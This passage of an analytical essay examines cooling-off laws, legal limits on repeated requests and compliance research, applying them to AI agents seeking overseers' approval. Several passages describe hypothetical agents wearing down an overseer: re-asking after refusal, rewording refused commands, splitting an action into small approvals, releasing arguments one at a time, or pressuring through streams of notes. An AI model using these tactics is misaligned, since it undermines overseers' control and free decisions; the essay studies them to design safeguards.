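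A compulsory right to withdraw is harder to justify for timeshares, consumer credit and life insurance. Buyers may be too optimistic about these contracts or give too little weight to distant costs. Eidenmüller doubts that two weeks will solve this, since a complicated contract is just as complicated after signing. But the sums are often large, sales staff often add pressure, and buyers can use the time to seek advice. Eidenmüller thinks these reasons together are enough to make the right compulsory.

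Eidenmüller would not extend the right to withdraw to all contracts, because most are sound and people would have less reason to think before signing. He also argues that businesses generally should not have it, because they are better informed and have experience of aggressive selling and time pressure. The point about experience is weaker when the problem is habituation, which experience causes.

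Eidenmüller also considers requiring buyers to confirm a purchase, and sees an advantage in it. People who have just bought something tend to notice whatever supports their choice, so they may keep a bad purchase that they are free to return. Having to confirm would make them reconsider it. Eidenmüller still rejects the idea, because most buyers would confirm, which would add a step to many sound contracts, and because some people would order things to use for a fortnight and then let the contract lapse.

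The second objection applies only if the seller delivers before the buyer confirms. If the seller waits for confirmation, no one can wear a wedding dress and then back out of buying it, though honest buyers have to wait too. The objection about extra steps is more serious, and its strength depends on how much trouble it is to confirm. In 1970, confirming meant writing to the seller. Replying to a text message would take a few seconds, but people could soon start approving a step that easy without thinking.

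### What the rules cost sellers

Sellers in the 1960s expected cooling-off laws to be very expensive. Amway's general counsel told a Senate committee in 1968 that the proposed law would bring the "total destruction of our industry". A cookware company feared that customers would place orders intending to cancel the next day. Others said that rivals, relatives and friends would talk buyers out of their purchases, or that buyers would agonize over whether to cancel.

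In Sovern's 2010 survey, 65% of the firms that answered said the right to cancel had cost them nothing, and another 18% said it had cost very little. Only 24 firms, or 16%, reported a higher cost. When the Commission asked for comments on its rule in 2009, it received six. The main association of direct sellers said the rule served a valuable purpose. The only merchant to object sold fresh fish and complained that customers who cancelled could keep the fish because the seller couldn't collect it for weeks.

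An earlier survey, which the Commission sponsored in 1981, found higher costs. Of 100 executives in door-to-door selling, 52 said the rule had cost their company something. Half of them reported spending on paper and printing, averaging about $7,200 in the previous year. A quarter had needed extra staff time, averaging about $17,900. Even so, 69% thought the rule had no overall effect on their company, and the rest divided almost evenly between harm and benefit. Sovern suggests that computers had made the paperwork cheaper by 2010, and that the executives in 1981 still remembered the expense of introducing the rule.

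Cooling-off rights cost sellers little partly because few customers use them. A firm that never receives a cancellation pays for little more than a printed form, and the firms in Sovern's survey said that few customers cancelled. In the test above, a lower *u* reduces both the benefit and much of the cost. The survey therefore refutes the prediction that cooling-off laws would ruin sellers, but it does not show that a frequently used right would be cheap.

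Sovern finds it implausible that cancellations are rare because the rule has succeeded in deterring pressure, since unscrupulous sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. The firms that rely most on pressure may also have declined to answer the survey, in which case it provides little evidence about them.

A right to cancel that hardly anyone uses can also do harm that does not appear in a seller's accounts, because lawmakers may believe they have dealt with the problem and look no further. Sellers can also cite the right to defend themselves. When First Alliance, which Sovern describes as a predatory lender, was in court over a loan, it told the press that the customer had had two opportunities to cancel.

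Low use would not limit the burden of the other two designs. A confirmation requirement adds a step to every sale that goes ahead, and a waiting period delays every buyer, including those who were never in doubt. The protests over house purchases are a better guide to the burden of a compulsory wait than Sovern's survey, which covered only a right that most customers ignored.

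## The case for limiting repeat requests

Cooling-off rules let people cancel something they have agreed to, but do little for people who refused. If White had got the magazine seller out of the house without signing, a right to cancel would not have stopped the seller from coming back the next evening and the evening after that.

A seller has no reason to ask again after a yes but can come back after every no, so even a small chance that the customer gives in on each visit adds up. The same thing happens with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask to store small files on a visitor's device, often for tracking. The lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, note that a website has little incentive to ask again while a visitor's consent is still valid. A refusal is easier to lose, because it too has to be stored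 in a cookie, and visitors who delete their cookies to protect their privacy see the banner again.

A limit on repeat requests makes a refusal last longer. Nobody has to prove that the request was improper, and the person who refused doesn't have to send a letter.

### Rules that set a number

Some of the most detailed limits apply to American debt collectors. US law forbids them to phone people repeatedly to annoy, abuse or harass them, but it sets no maximum number of calls. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) added numerical limits in Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector may call a person about a debt up to seven times in seven days. After a phone conversation about the debt, the collector must wait a week from the day of that conversation before calling about it again. The Code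 of Federal Regulations (2025) still contains both limits.

The limits are presumptions, so either side can try to rebut them. Seven calls in one afternoon are within the weekly number but could still show an intent to harass, and so could calls to someone who has already refused to pay. A person who refuses to pay may still owe the money, so a collector has a better reason to ask again than a magazine seller has, which makes a limit as high as seven calls a week easier to justify. People can also tell the collector to stop calling, and with a few exceptions it must.

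The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets a longer period for the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from its different services. If the user refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year, which, read literally, allows one repeat in that time.

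Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its list of practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines includes repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. The Act sets no maximum number of requests, and Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices or by EU data protection law, so many consent prompts fall outside it.

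The EU may limit how soon cookie banners can ask again after a refusal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have made websites wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose, and let people set their browsers to refuse for them. In October 2026 the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, agreed on a weaker version that cut the wait to four months and removed the articles on browser signals, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions for asking sooner, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

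None of this is law yet. Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The Council's text would give member states 24 months to write the rule into national law (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), so it may not bind websites until 2029.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal but accepts that making refusals last longer is a legitimate aim. Media companies, which depend heavily on consent to finance their work, called the restrictions on asking for it "disproportionate and unworkable" in a statement quoted in Advanced Television's *Media raises concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Publishers presumably expect some people who refuse once to agree when asked again, since they would lose little revenue from a compulsory wait if nearly everyone refused again.

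### Asking a suspect again

American courts have had to decide when police may resume questioning a suspect who has asked for a lawyer. In January 1976 police in Arizona arrested Robert Edwards for robbery, burglary and murder. Edwards said he wanted a lawyer before making a deal, and the questioning stopped. The next morning two detectives came to the jail. Edwards told the guard he did not want to talk to anyone, but the guard said he had to. The detectives read him his rights again. Edwards agreed to talk once he had heard an alleged accomplice's recorded statement, and then incriminated himself.

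In Edwards v. Arizona (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the prosecution should not have used Edwards's statement. Once a suspect in custody has asked for a lawyer, police may not question the suspect again until a lawyer is available, unless the suspect starts the conversation. If police ask again anyway, the suspect's agreement to talk does not count as giving up the right to a lawyer, even if police have repeated the warning about the suspect's rights.

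The Court later described the purpose as preventing police from badgering suspects into giving up a right they have already claimed. Judges presume that the badgering made the suspect give in, without having to establish this in each case, and keep the statement out of the prosecution's main case. This is close to what Senator Moss hoped cooling-off rules would do, because a yes obtained by asking again is much less useful to the person who asked.

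The 1981 decision did not say when the bar would end. In 2003 a detective visited Michael Shatzer, who was in prison for another offence, to ask about the alleged sexual abuse of his son. Shatzer refused to talk without a lawyer, and the detective left. Two and a half years later a social worker passed on more specific allegations, and a different detective visited him. This time Shatzer agreed to talk and made damaging admissions. In Maryland v. Shatzer (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use them, ruling that the bar on renewed questioning ends once a suspect has been out of custody for 14 days.

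Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, thought two weeks gave a suspect plenty of time to get used to normal life again, talk to friends and a lawyer, and shake off any remaining pressure from custody. Without a required gap, police could release a suspect, rearrest them soon afterwards and question them again. Scalia admitted that the Court rarely sets exact time limits for police, but argued that officers need to know beforehand when they can lawfully resume questioning.

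The Court did not need to set a number of days to decide the case, since a gap of two and a half years would satisfy almost any limit. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have ended the bar as soon as custody ended, objected that the Court had not explained why it chose 14 days rather than 0, 10 or 100. Justice John Paul Stevens thought that 14 days could be too short. Police tell suspects that they can have a lawyer before any questioning. If officers come back two weeks later without one, Stevens argued, the suspect is likely to conclude that they lied and no such right exists. On this view, the delay may do little good, because the suspect has learned that refusing does not work.

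Thomas's objection applies to other re-asking limits too. The Council's four-month limit looks more like a compromise between governments than an estimate of how long a refusal needs protection. An arbitrary limit can still be useful if everyone can check whether it was followed, and there are reasons for limits to differ. A website visitor loses very little if nobody asks about cookies for a year, but a debtor who hears nothing for a year may face a larger debt.

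### What counts as the same request

How easily people can evade a limit on repeat requests depends largely on how the rule defines a repeat. Regulation F counts calls separately for each debt, so a collector pursuing three debts can make 21 unanswered calls to the same person in a week and still be presumed to comply. Student loans serviced under one account number count as a single debt, but debts on three credit cards count separately.

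Text messages and emails do not count towards the seven-call limit. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) reported that collectors appeared to be keeping to the call limits, but that many consumer advocates had noticed more emails and texts since the rule took effect. One would expect this from businesses looking for the nearest unblocked strategy. The evidence is weak, though, because it consists of advocates' impressions, and some of them said that pandemic-era changes in debt collection made the rule's effects hard to isolate.

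The CFPB had anticipated this problem and included a general ban on harassment in its rule, which covers every means of communication and considers their combined effect. In one of its examples, a collector makes seven calls in a week and also sends a series of emails. Neither the calls nor the emails would break the rules on their own, but together they probably amount to harassment. The general ban therefore covers at least some ways around the clear numerical limit on calls, though it is harder to tell in advance what it prohibits.

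The European rules apply to a new request "for the same purpose". Schöttle and Calabro say it is unclear how this will work for services with several partly distinct functions. A website refused consent for personalised advertising might ask a week later for consent to recommend offers. Draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act would also prohibit slightly altered requests within the year, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. That would deal with simple rewording, but someone would still have to decide which alterations count as slight. A company could also avoid a limit by having a different company ask. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a Council draft from earlier in 2026 that also applied the six-month wait to companies that place cookies through someone else's website.

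The Supreme Court defined a repeat much more broadly in Arizona v. Roberson (1988). A suspect arrested for one burglary had asked for a lawyer. Three days later, while he was still in custody, another officer who didn't know about the request questioned him about a different burglary. The Court held that the bar still applied. A similar rule for AI agents would cover a second agent, or a new session of the first, even if it had no record of the overseer's refusal, so developers would have to store refusals where every agent could find them.

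A definition this broad also blocks many reasonable questions, and the Court does not apply it to every refusal. In Michigan v. Mosley (1975), a suspect declined to answer questions about some robberies but did not ask for a lawyer. More than two hours later, another detective gave him fresh warnings and asked about a murder, and the Court allowed it. The Court later explained that people who ask for a lawyer have shown that they do not feel able to handle questioning alone, so they need stronger protection than people who only decline to talk.

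### Who can restart the conversation

Most of these rules let a person who has refused bring the subject up again, since the purpose is to protect that person's decision. But it is hard to tell when they have done so. In Oregon v. Bradshaw (1983), a suspect who had asked for a lawyer later asked an officer, "Well, what is going to happen to me now?" Four justices thought this was enough to reopen the conversation, four disagreed, and the ninth voted to admit the confession on other grounds. An anxious question about what will happen next is very weak evidence that a suspect wants to be questioned again.

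Regulation F requires clearer permission and makes it expire. If a consumer ends a call with "call back on Monday", the collector can do so without using up any of its seven calls. The permission lasts at most seven days, and ends earlier if the consumer withdraws it or speaks with the collector about the debt by phone again. Without an expiry date, a collector could keep relying on one polite remark for months.

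The rules also differ in what must happen during the waiting period. The 14 days in the Shatzer decision count only if the suspect is out of custody, so two weeks in a police cell would not be enough. Shatzer had stayed in prison throughout, but the Court treated his return to ordinary prison life as a break because that was his normal life at the time. The waiting periods for debt collectors and websites run for a set time, whatever else the person is dealing with. Someone who refuses one website's cookies may see hundreds of banners from other sites during the four months before that site can ask again, so the wait does not give them a rest from being asked.

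### When the facts change

The main objection to limiting repeat requests is that people can refuse as hastily as they agree, and a limit keeps mistaken refusals in place along with sound ones. The agent that asked to delete the folder of photographs, for example, could not come back to say that a backup existed.

Regulation F makes some allowance for urgent information. Suppose a debtor's payment fails the day before a late fee becomes due, and only the creditor can waive the fee. A collector that calls to warn the debtor can use these circumstances to rebut the presumption that it broke the rule on repeat calls, even if the two spoke a few days earlier. The call has to give the debtor a chance to avoid a real harm, the harm has to be outside the collector's control, and time has to be short.

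A collector that calls about a "one-time only" discount expiring tomorrow does not qualify, because the collector decides when the discount ends. This test would also rule out the courier's warning of worse terms tomorrow, even if the warning is true, because the company controls the deadline. Under the same test, an agent could warn a second time about a disk that is filling up, but not about a time limit it had set itself.

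The police cases are stricter. Edwards incriminated himself after hearing new evidence, and the Court still excluded the statement. Police who have new evidence can take it to the suspect's lawyer. In the Roberson case, the Court added that police may tell a suspect about a second investigation, as long as they do not interrogate them. The suspect can then decide whether to talk. An agent could likewise tell the overseer in a note that a backup exists, without requesting anything, and let the overseer decide whether to return to the question.

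The weakness of this solution is that a statement can work as a request. In Rhode Island v. Innis (1980), a murder suspect had asked for a lawyer. On the way to the station, two officers talked to each other about the danger that a child from a nearby school for disabled children might find the missing shotgun. The suspect interrupted and offered to show them where it was. The Court ruled that interrogation includes any words that police should know are reasonably likely to draw an incriminating response, but decided that this conversation did not qualify. An agent could put similar pressure on an overseer with a stream of true notes about the harm the delay was causing. A limit on requests would therefore need some limit on notes as well.

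An agent can also take new information to someone other than the overseer who refused, much as police can give evidence to a suspect's lawyer. A colleague who had not received the earlier requests could consider the refusal and the new fact together, and decide whether the overseer should hear about it. The decision on the action itself should stay with the overseer, because otherwise the agent could ask one colleague after another until someone said yes. This review takes up the colleague's time and may be too slow in an emergency, such as when a disk will be full in ten minutes, so urgent warnings would still need a direct route to the overseer.

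Any exception for new facts also gives the asker a reason to save some for later. An agent with five arguments for deleting a folder could offer one at a time, and each would count as new to the overseer. A better exception would cover only facts that the agent did not have, and could not reasonably have found, when it first asked. The agent would then have to check for a backup before making its first request. Under that rule, the overseer in the example would not learn about the backup if the agent had forgotten to mention it, so the agent should still be able to leave a note about it without asking again.

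## Does asking again make people give in?

A limit on repeated requests also blocks some fair ones, so it is worth having only if asking again gets people to agree to things they would otherwise keep refusing. Debt collectors and publishers act as though it does. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people hear two requests in a row, but the second request usually differs from the first, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from asking again.

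### A second favour after a refusal

Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, sent 19 Stanford students to ask strangers for favours. Each student stopped 15 people walking from the student union towards a plaza near the post office and asked each of them to fill in a one-page questionnaire. Whatever the person answered, the student then asked them to post a letter, which would take them at most 50 yards out of their way. A separate group of adults had rated the two favours as about equally large.

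The students predicted beforehand that 34% of people would fill in the questionnaire, and 33% did. They predicted that only 18% of the people who refused would take the letter, but 43% did.

Newark and colleagues think the students overlooked how unpleasant it is to turn somebody down twice. A person who has just refused a favour feels awkward or guilty about refusing another, and may say yes to avoid that feeling. The person asking doesn't realise this and concludes that someone who refused once must be unhelpful. In two online studies, people imagined either making or receiving a second request after a refusal. Those who imagined receiving it expected more discomfort from refusing again than those who imagined making it predicted. The more discomfort the imagined receivers expected, the more likely they thought they were to agree.

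The evidence that a first refusal makes the second one harder is less clear. It comes only from the two online studies, because the strangers at Stanford were not asked how they felt. One online study used two large favours, hosting someone for a weekend and then helping them move house. Potential helpers expected more discomfort if they had refused the first favour than if they had granted it (4.8 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). The other study began with a real favour that people remembered, and its result was the opposite (4.2 after refusing, 4.9 after agreeing).

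A bigger problem with using the Stanford experiment as evidence about persistence is that the second favour was different from the first. Someone late for a class might refuse a questionnaire but happily carry a letter to a post office on their way. The experiment also had no comparison group of strangers who were asked only to take the letter. If 60% of people would have taken it without the earlier request, then 43% would mean that refusing the questionnaire had made people less willing to help. The experiment is good evidence that the students were too pessimistic, but much weaker evidence about whether asking again wears people down. Newark and colleagues even suggest that repeating virtually the same request could seem rude, which would make it easier to refuse.

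In an experiment published in 2011, the psychologist Dariusz Dolinski compared how often people agree to a first request with how often they agree to a different one after refusing the first. A visitor to student dormitories asked for help for a blind friend. Some students were first asked to complete a half-hour survey, and others to read five pages of a textbook into a recorder. Each student later heard the other request. About 49% agreed to the request they heard first, which is the rate of agreement without any build-up. Of the 102 students who refused the first request and heard the other one straight away, 58% agreed to the second.

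People who have just refused are likely to be less helpful than average, so a figure above 49% suggests that refusing made some of them more willing to help. The gap is small enough that chance could account for part of it. Dolinski's explanation is that people could not easily compare the two tasks, so the second looked like an alternative and perhaps a concession. If that is right, a request that was plainly the same as the first would not have this advantage.

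### Asking for less

The best-known way to use a refusal is the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a request so large that almost everyone rejects it, then asks for what they wanted all along. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues described it in 1975. In their first experiment, they asked students on a university campus to counsel juvenile offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of these young people on a single two-hour trip to the zoo. Half of the students agreed.

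When the researchers asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. Another group heard about both the counselling and the zoo trip and could choose either, and 25% of them chose the zoo trip. The technique worked much better when people had to turn down the larger request first, so just hearing about that request was not enough.

Cialdini and colleagues attributed this to a social rule that people should answer one concession with another. The asker has dropped the request for two years of counselling, so the student feels some obligation to give way as well. The technique fails when a different person makes the second request, which fits this theory because the newcomer has conceded nothing. But the theory also predicts that a bigger concession will produce more agreement, and later reviews found no such pattern.

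Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge proposed in 1997 that the technique works through guilt. People feel bad about refusing a worthy cause and can make up for it by accepting the smaller request. This would explain why the technique works less well for companies than for charities, since few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something. Guilt doesn't explain as easily why the technique fails when a second person makes the smaller request, because helping that person should relieve guilt too. Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule found in 2008 that the technique worked less well if the asker said they understood that the person might not be able to accept. That finding fits the guilt theory, and it also suggests that people who want to ask twice without applying pressure could say the same.

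The door-in-the-face technique can also backfire. In 2002 Magdalena Paska asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition to remove the parking spaces reserved for disabled people. Of the drivers she asked directly, 37.5% signed. She asked others to collect signatures for the petition before asking them to sign it. All of them refused to collect signatures, and only 12.5% then agreed to sign. Refusing the larger request may have given them time to notice what the petition was for. Most experiments on the technique involve good causes, so they may overstate how well it works for a request that people have moral reasons to refuse.

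### Testing whether persistence is enough

The door-in-the-face technique involves two requests, so it may work only because people are asked twice. A second request could suggest that the asker really needs help. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 24 students in each of three groups. One group heard the request for two years of counselling and then the request for the zoo trip, and 54% agreed to the trip. A second group heard only the zoo request, and 33% agreed.

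The third group heard two requests of the same size. The researchers first asked these students to take the young people to a museum for two hours and then, whatever the answer, to take them to the zoo for two hours. 33% agreed to the zoo trip, the same as in the group asked only about the zoo. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the concession, not persistence, produced the effect.

In the third group, eight students agreed to the museum, and seven of them also agreed to the zoo. Of the 16 who refused the museum, only one (6%) agreed to the zoo, far below the 43% who took the letter at Stanford. The zoo trip was a bigger favour than posting a letter, but it was also much more like the request the students had just refused. This is about as close as the classic experiments come to a repeat request.

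Even a low rate can make repeated requests worthwhile for a seller, though, because the seller makes the same offer each time and needs only one yes. If a person who has refused gives in with probability *p* each time the request is repeated, the chance of at least one yes in *n* further attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 16, ten more attempts would get a yes from 48% of people.

That calculation assumes that *p* stays the same with each request. It might rise, because each refusal is more tiresome than the last. Or it might fall, because the people still refusing after five requests are the most determined, or because they have become annoyed. Cialdini's experiment stopped at two requests, so we can't tell from it which is true. The estimate of *p* is also very rough, because it rests on one student out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to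 about 30%.

In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the third experiment in Germany. Their helpers approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, as Genschow describes in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. According to results quoted in a reader's notes on the annotation service Hypothesis (2021), 51.3% agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the large request, compared with 37.9% of those asked only about the trip and 29.6% of those who heard two requests of equal size.

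Asking twice for the same amount did no better in Cologne than asking once, and possibly did worse. With about 140 people in each group, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The 29.6% also includes people who had agreed to the first request, so it does not measure how many refusers changed their minds. FORRT's entry on the 1975 paper, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists no other replication. The result has held up on two continents, but the people tested on both were mainly students, who could refuse and walk away.

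### When the second request only sounds easier

Asking again worked slightly better in a telephone experiment. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, had callers ask students to spend two hours at a mental health agency, doing either office work or counselling. If a student refused one job, the caller offered the other. In one version, the caller added that the second job was less advantageous to the caller but just as important to the programme. Eight of the 20 students who had refused the first job accepted the second, compared with six of the 21 students who heard a single request.

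The difference between 40% and 29% could easily be due to chance. But the comparison excludes four students in the two-request group who accepted the first job. With them included, 12 of the 24 students in that group agreed to a job. An organisation that needs volunteers and does not mind which job they do would reasonably keep asking.

In another version, the caller said that the second job was just as important but easier for the student, and 15 of 19 agreed to do it. The rate was similar when the caller first asked for two years' work, after which 13 of 17 agreed to the two-hour job. Callers varied which job came first, so they told some students that office work was easier than counselling and told others the opposite. Both jobs took two hours, so the students were apparently responding to the description.

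Miller and colleagues concluded that the technique depends on how small the second request seems next to the first, and that the asker does not have to sacrifice anything. They admitted that a simple contrast in size could not explain why the technique fails when a different person makes the second request, but suggested that people may have no reason to compare requests from different sources. Whichever theory is right, limits on re-asking are hard to draft, because an agent that rewords a refused command to sound more modest might gain more than one that simply repeats it.

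### Starting small

The foot-in-the-door technique works the other way round, starting with a small request that most people accept and following it with a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced it in 1966. They phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later they phoned again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing all the household products, free to look through the cupboards. Among the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

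In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. When this was the first request, 17% said yes. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% said yes. A different person made the second request, so people were not simply obliging someone they had already helped. The researchers thought that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as people who do such things. Later reviews of many such experiments found a much smaller average effect.

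None of this involves repeating a refused request, so a limit on asking after a refusal would not prevent it. It matters here because a person who wants approval for something large can get it through a series of small approvals. The earlier example of an agent that divides one action into five is partly a foot-in-the-door technique. The difference is that each of the five approvals also permits part of the action, so the last request may look small because little of the action is left to refuse.

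A related trick changes the terms after someone has agreed. Cialdini and other colleagues called this the low-ball technique and published experiments on it in 1978. They invited students to take part in a study and, once the students had agreed, told them it began at seven in the morning. They then asked the students to confirm, and 56% did, compared with 31% who agreed when the researchers mentioned the time at the start. Most of those who confirmed turned up, so the technique affected what people did as well as what they said.

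The low-ball technique seems to work because people find it harder to back out when the person asking is someone they have already said yes to. In a 1981 study, Jerry Burger and Richard Petty offered students credit for taking part in an experiment, then told them that no credit was available and asked again. When the same researcher made both requests, 55% of the students still agreed. When a different researcher made the second request, only 15% did, compared with 20% of students who heard only the unpaid request, so having agreed earlier did little by itself.

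### Saying yes and following through

A person who says yes under pressure may still not do what they agreed to. Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe reviewed 35 years of research on the door-in-the-face technique, looking separately at whether people agreed to a request and whether they carried it out. The University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) reports that the technique got clearly more people to agree than a plain request did, but its effect on whether they went on to help was small and not statistically significant.

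The correlation between the technique and helping was 0.126, where 0 means no relationship. If half of all the people in a study helped, a correlation of that size would mean about 56% of one group helped and 44% of the other, a difference a charity would welcome. The press release therefore goes a little too far in treating the result as a sign that the technique doesn't work on behaviour. It is fairer to conclude that nobody knows whether the effect on behaviour is modest or absent.

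Individual experiments disagree. Miller and colleagues arranged for students who agreed by phone to come in and meet the head of the volunteer programme. Of all the students who had first refused two years of work, 65% came, against 14% of those who had heard a single request. The groups had only 17 and 21 students, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap is large. Reingen and Kernan (1979), in *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, tested both the door-in-the-face and the foot-in-the-door techniques by asking people for information for a commercial purpose. The foot-in-the-door technique did better, but actual compliance did not differ significantly from compliance with a plain request.

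People who agree to do something later can still fail to turn up, so a gap between promises and actions protects them. It doesn't protect White, whose signature on the contract was immediately binding. An overseer who approves the deletion of a folder is in the same position, because the agent can delete it within seconds. In these cases, saying yes is the action, so the effect that matters is the larger one, on verbal agreement.

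### The same request, several times

Few experiments repeat an identical request three or more times, although this case matters most. White gave in to a third pitch, and cookie banners and permission prompts can return dozens of times. An experiment with two requests can measure how awkward it is to refuse again, but it can barely test whether repeated requests wear people down, because most people can put up with one more question.

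In 2009, Franklin Boster and colleagues described a technique they named "dump-and-chase". A researcher asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. If they refused without giving a reason, the researcher asked why not. If they gave a reason, the researcher argued that it was no real obstacle and asked again. About 40% of people agreed at once, and 60% had agreed by the end.

The total can only go up as the researcher keeps asking, so the rise means about a third of those who first refused gave in. The samples were too small to show how far this would hold elsewhere. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to hand out brochures for a theatre group. Dump-and-chase got more agreement than a request with a token reason, but no more than the door-in-the-face or foot-in-the-door techniques.

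The technique also combines persistence with argument. Suppose a passer-by says they have a bus to catch in 20 minutes, and the researcher points out that they would still have time. If the passer-by then agrees, they may have been convinced, or they may have run out of excuses and found it embarrassing to refuse without one. Researchers would count both as successes, but a re-asking limit is meant to prevent only the second. To tell them apart, researchers would need a group in which the asker repeated the request in the same words and never answered an objection.

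Website experiments are cleaner because software can repeat a request identically to thousands of people. Some test "dark patterns", which are screens that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In one experiment, which Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency, people were offered a data protection and identity theft plan. When they could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. A mild dark pattern raised this to 26%, and an aggressive one, which showed several more screens to people who tried to decline, raised it to 42%.

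Some people left the experiment partway through. Counting them as refusals lowers the acceptance rate for the aggressive version to 37%, which implies that roughly one person in eight left during that version. Hardly anyone left the other versions. Pressure therefore increased both acceptances and departures, so a company that looked only at completed sessions would overestimate how well pressure worked.

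This experiment matters partly because the requests came from a web page rather than a person. Most theories of why people yield to a second request involve obligation to the asker or guilt about letting the asker down, and it is not obvious that people feel much of either towards a web page. Acceptance still nearly quadrupled. However, the aggressive version combined repeated offers with other obstacles, such as making people wait before they could continue, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from repetition.

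In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues studied nagging separately and reported the first published evidence that it works on its own. This is the most direct support so far for limiting repeat requests, and it came only decades after American courts began to limit the repeated questioning of suspects.

### Does refusing use up self-control?

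One popular explanation is that people give in because refusing takes willpower, and willpower runs out. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed the general theory, known as ego depletion, that every act of self-control draws on a single limited supply. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Those who had to eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had been free to eat the biscuits.

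In 2009, Bob Fennis, Loes Janssen and Kathleen Vohs applied the theory to compliance. They proposed that techniques such as foot-in-the-door work in two stages. First, dealing with an initial request or a series of questions uses up self-control. Then people fall back on simple rules, such as returning a favour or acting consistently, which makes them more likely to agree to the next request. In a series of experiments, people who had just done something demanding complied more often with requests from charities.

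Even taken at face value, the experiments do not quite show that each request weakens a person's ability to refuse the next. If they did, that would be a strong case against repeat requests. The participants' effort came mainly from answering questions and doing tasks, and the researchers did not make them refuse the same request over and over. Applying the results to repeat requests assumes that refusing has the same effect as answering.

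The underlying theory has also done badly in large tests. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues published an attempt to produce ego depletion using an agreed procedure in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants. People who had done a task requiring self-control performed almost exactly as well on the next task as people who had done an easier one. Defenders of the theory objected that the first task was not demanding enough. Vohs, who co-wrote the compliance study, then led a project in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants, using procedures chosen with the help of experts on the theory. Its main result was also close to zero. Another project, in 12 laboratories, found a small effect.

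These projects leave little reason to believe that a few minutes of self-control drains a general supply of willpower, or to base the case for a re-asking limit on that idea. They do not rule out that people tire of making decisions, because the tasks were short. Participants did not spend an afternoon with a salesman at home or a working day reviewing an AI agent's actions, which involves a separate kind of fatigue. The projects also did not measure compliance.

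People can still give in to repeated requests even if the theory is wrong, as White did simply to end the visit. Suppose a householder expects *k* more pitches, each as unpleasant as losing an amount *c*, and would lose *L* by agreeing. Agreeing is then the smaller loss whenever *k* × *c* is greater than *L*. If the householder expects five more pitches and each is as unpleasant as losing $3, it makes sense even for a well-rested person with perfect self-control to accept any bad bargain that costs less than $15.

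This account explains some details of White's case that willpower does not. The false promise of easy cancellation reduced *L*. The seller kept starting again from the beginning, which increased both *c* and *k* because it suggested that he was prepared to go on all evening. In Cialdini's third experiment, by contrast, the second request took a few seconds and the students had little reason to expect a third, which may be why only one of the 16 who had refused gave in.

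It also suggests how a limit on repeated requests could work without relying on rest. If people know that the rules allow only one more request, *k* is one, and they have much less to gain by giving in. They would have to know about the limit and believe in it, because a householder who thinks the seller will ignore it still expects many more requests. Researchers could test this by repeating the same request to two groups and telling only one how many more to expect. If the informed group held out more often, attrition would depend on what people expect. If both groups gave in equally often, tiredness or the discomfort of refusing would be a better explanation, and announcing a limit would help less than enforcing a low one.

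## Does a delay undo the effects of haste and pressure?

Cooling-off laws, and Senator Moss's argument for them, assume that the effect of a sales pitch wears off within a few days. Experiments suggest that the effects of pressure can fade within minutes or days or last for weeks, depending on the kind of pressure. They also suggest that a short deadline harms people's judgement less than one might expect.

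### What a short deadline does

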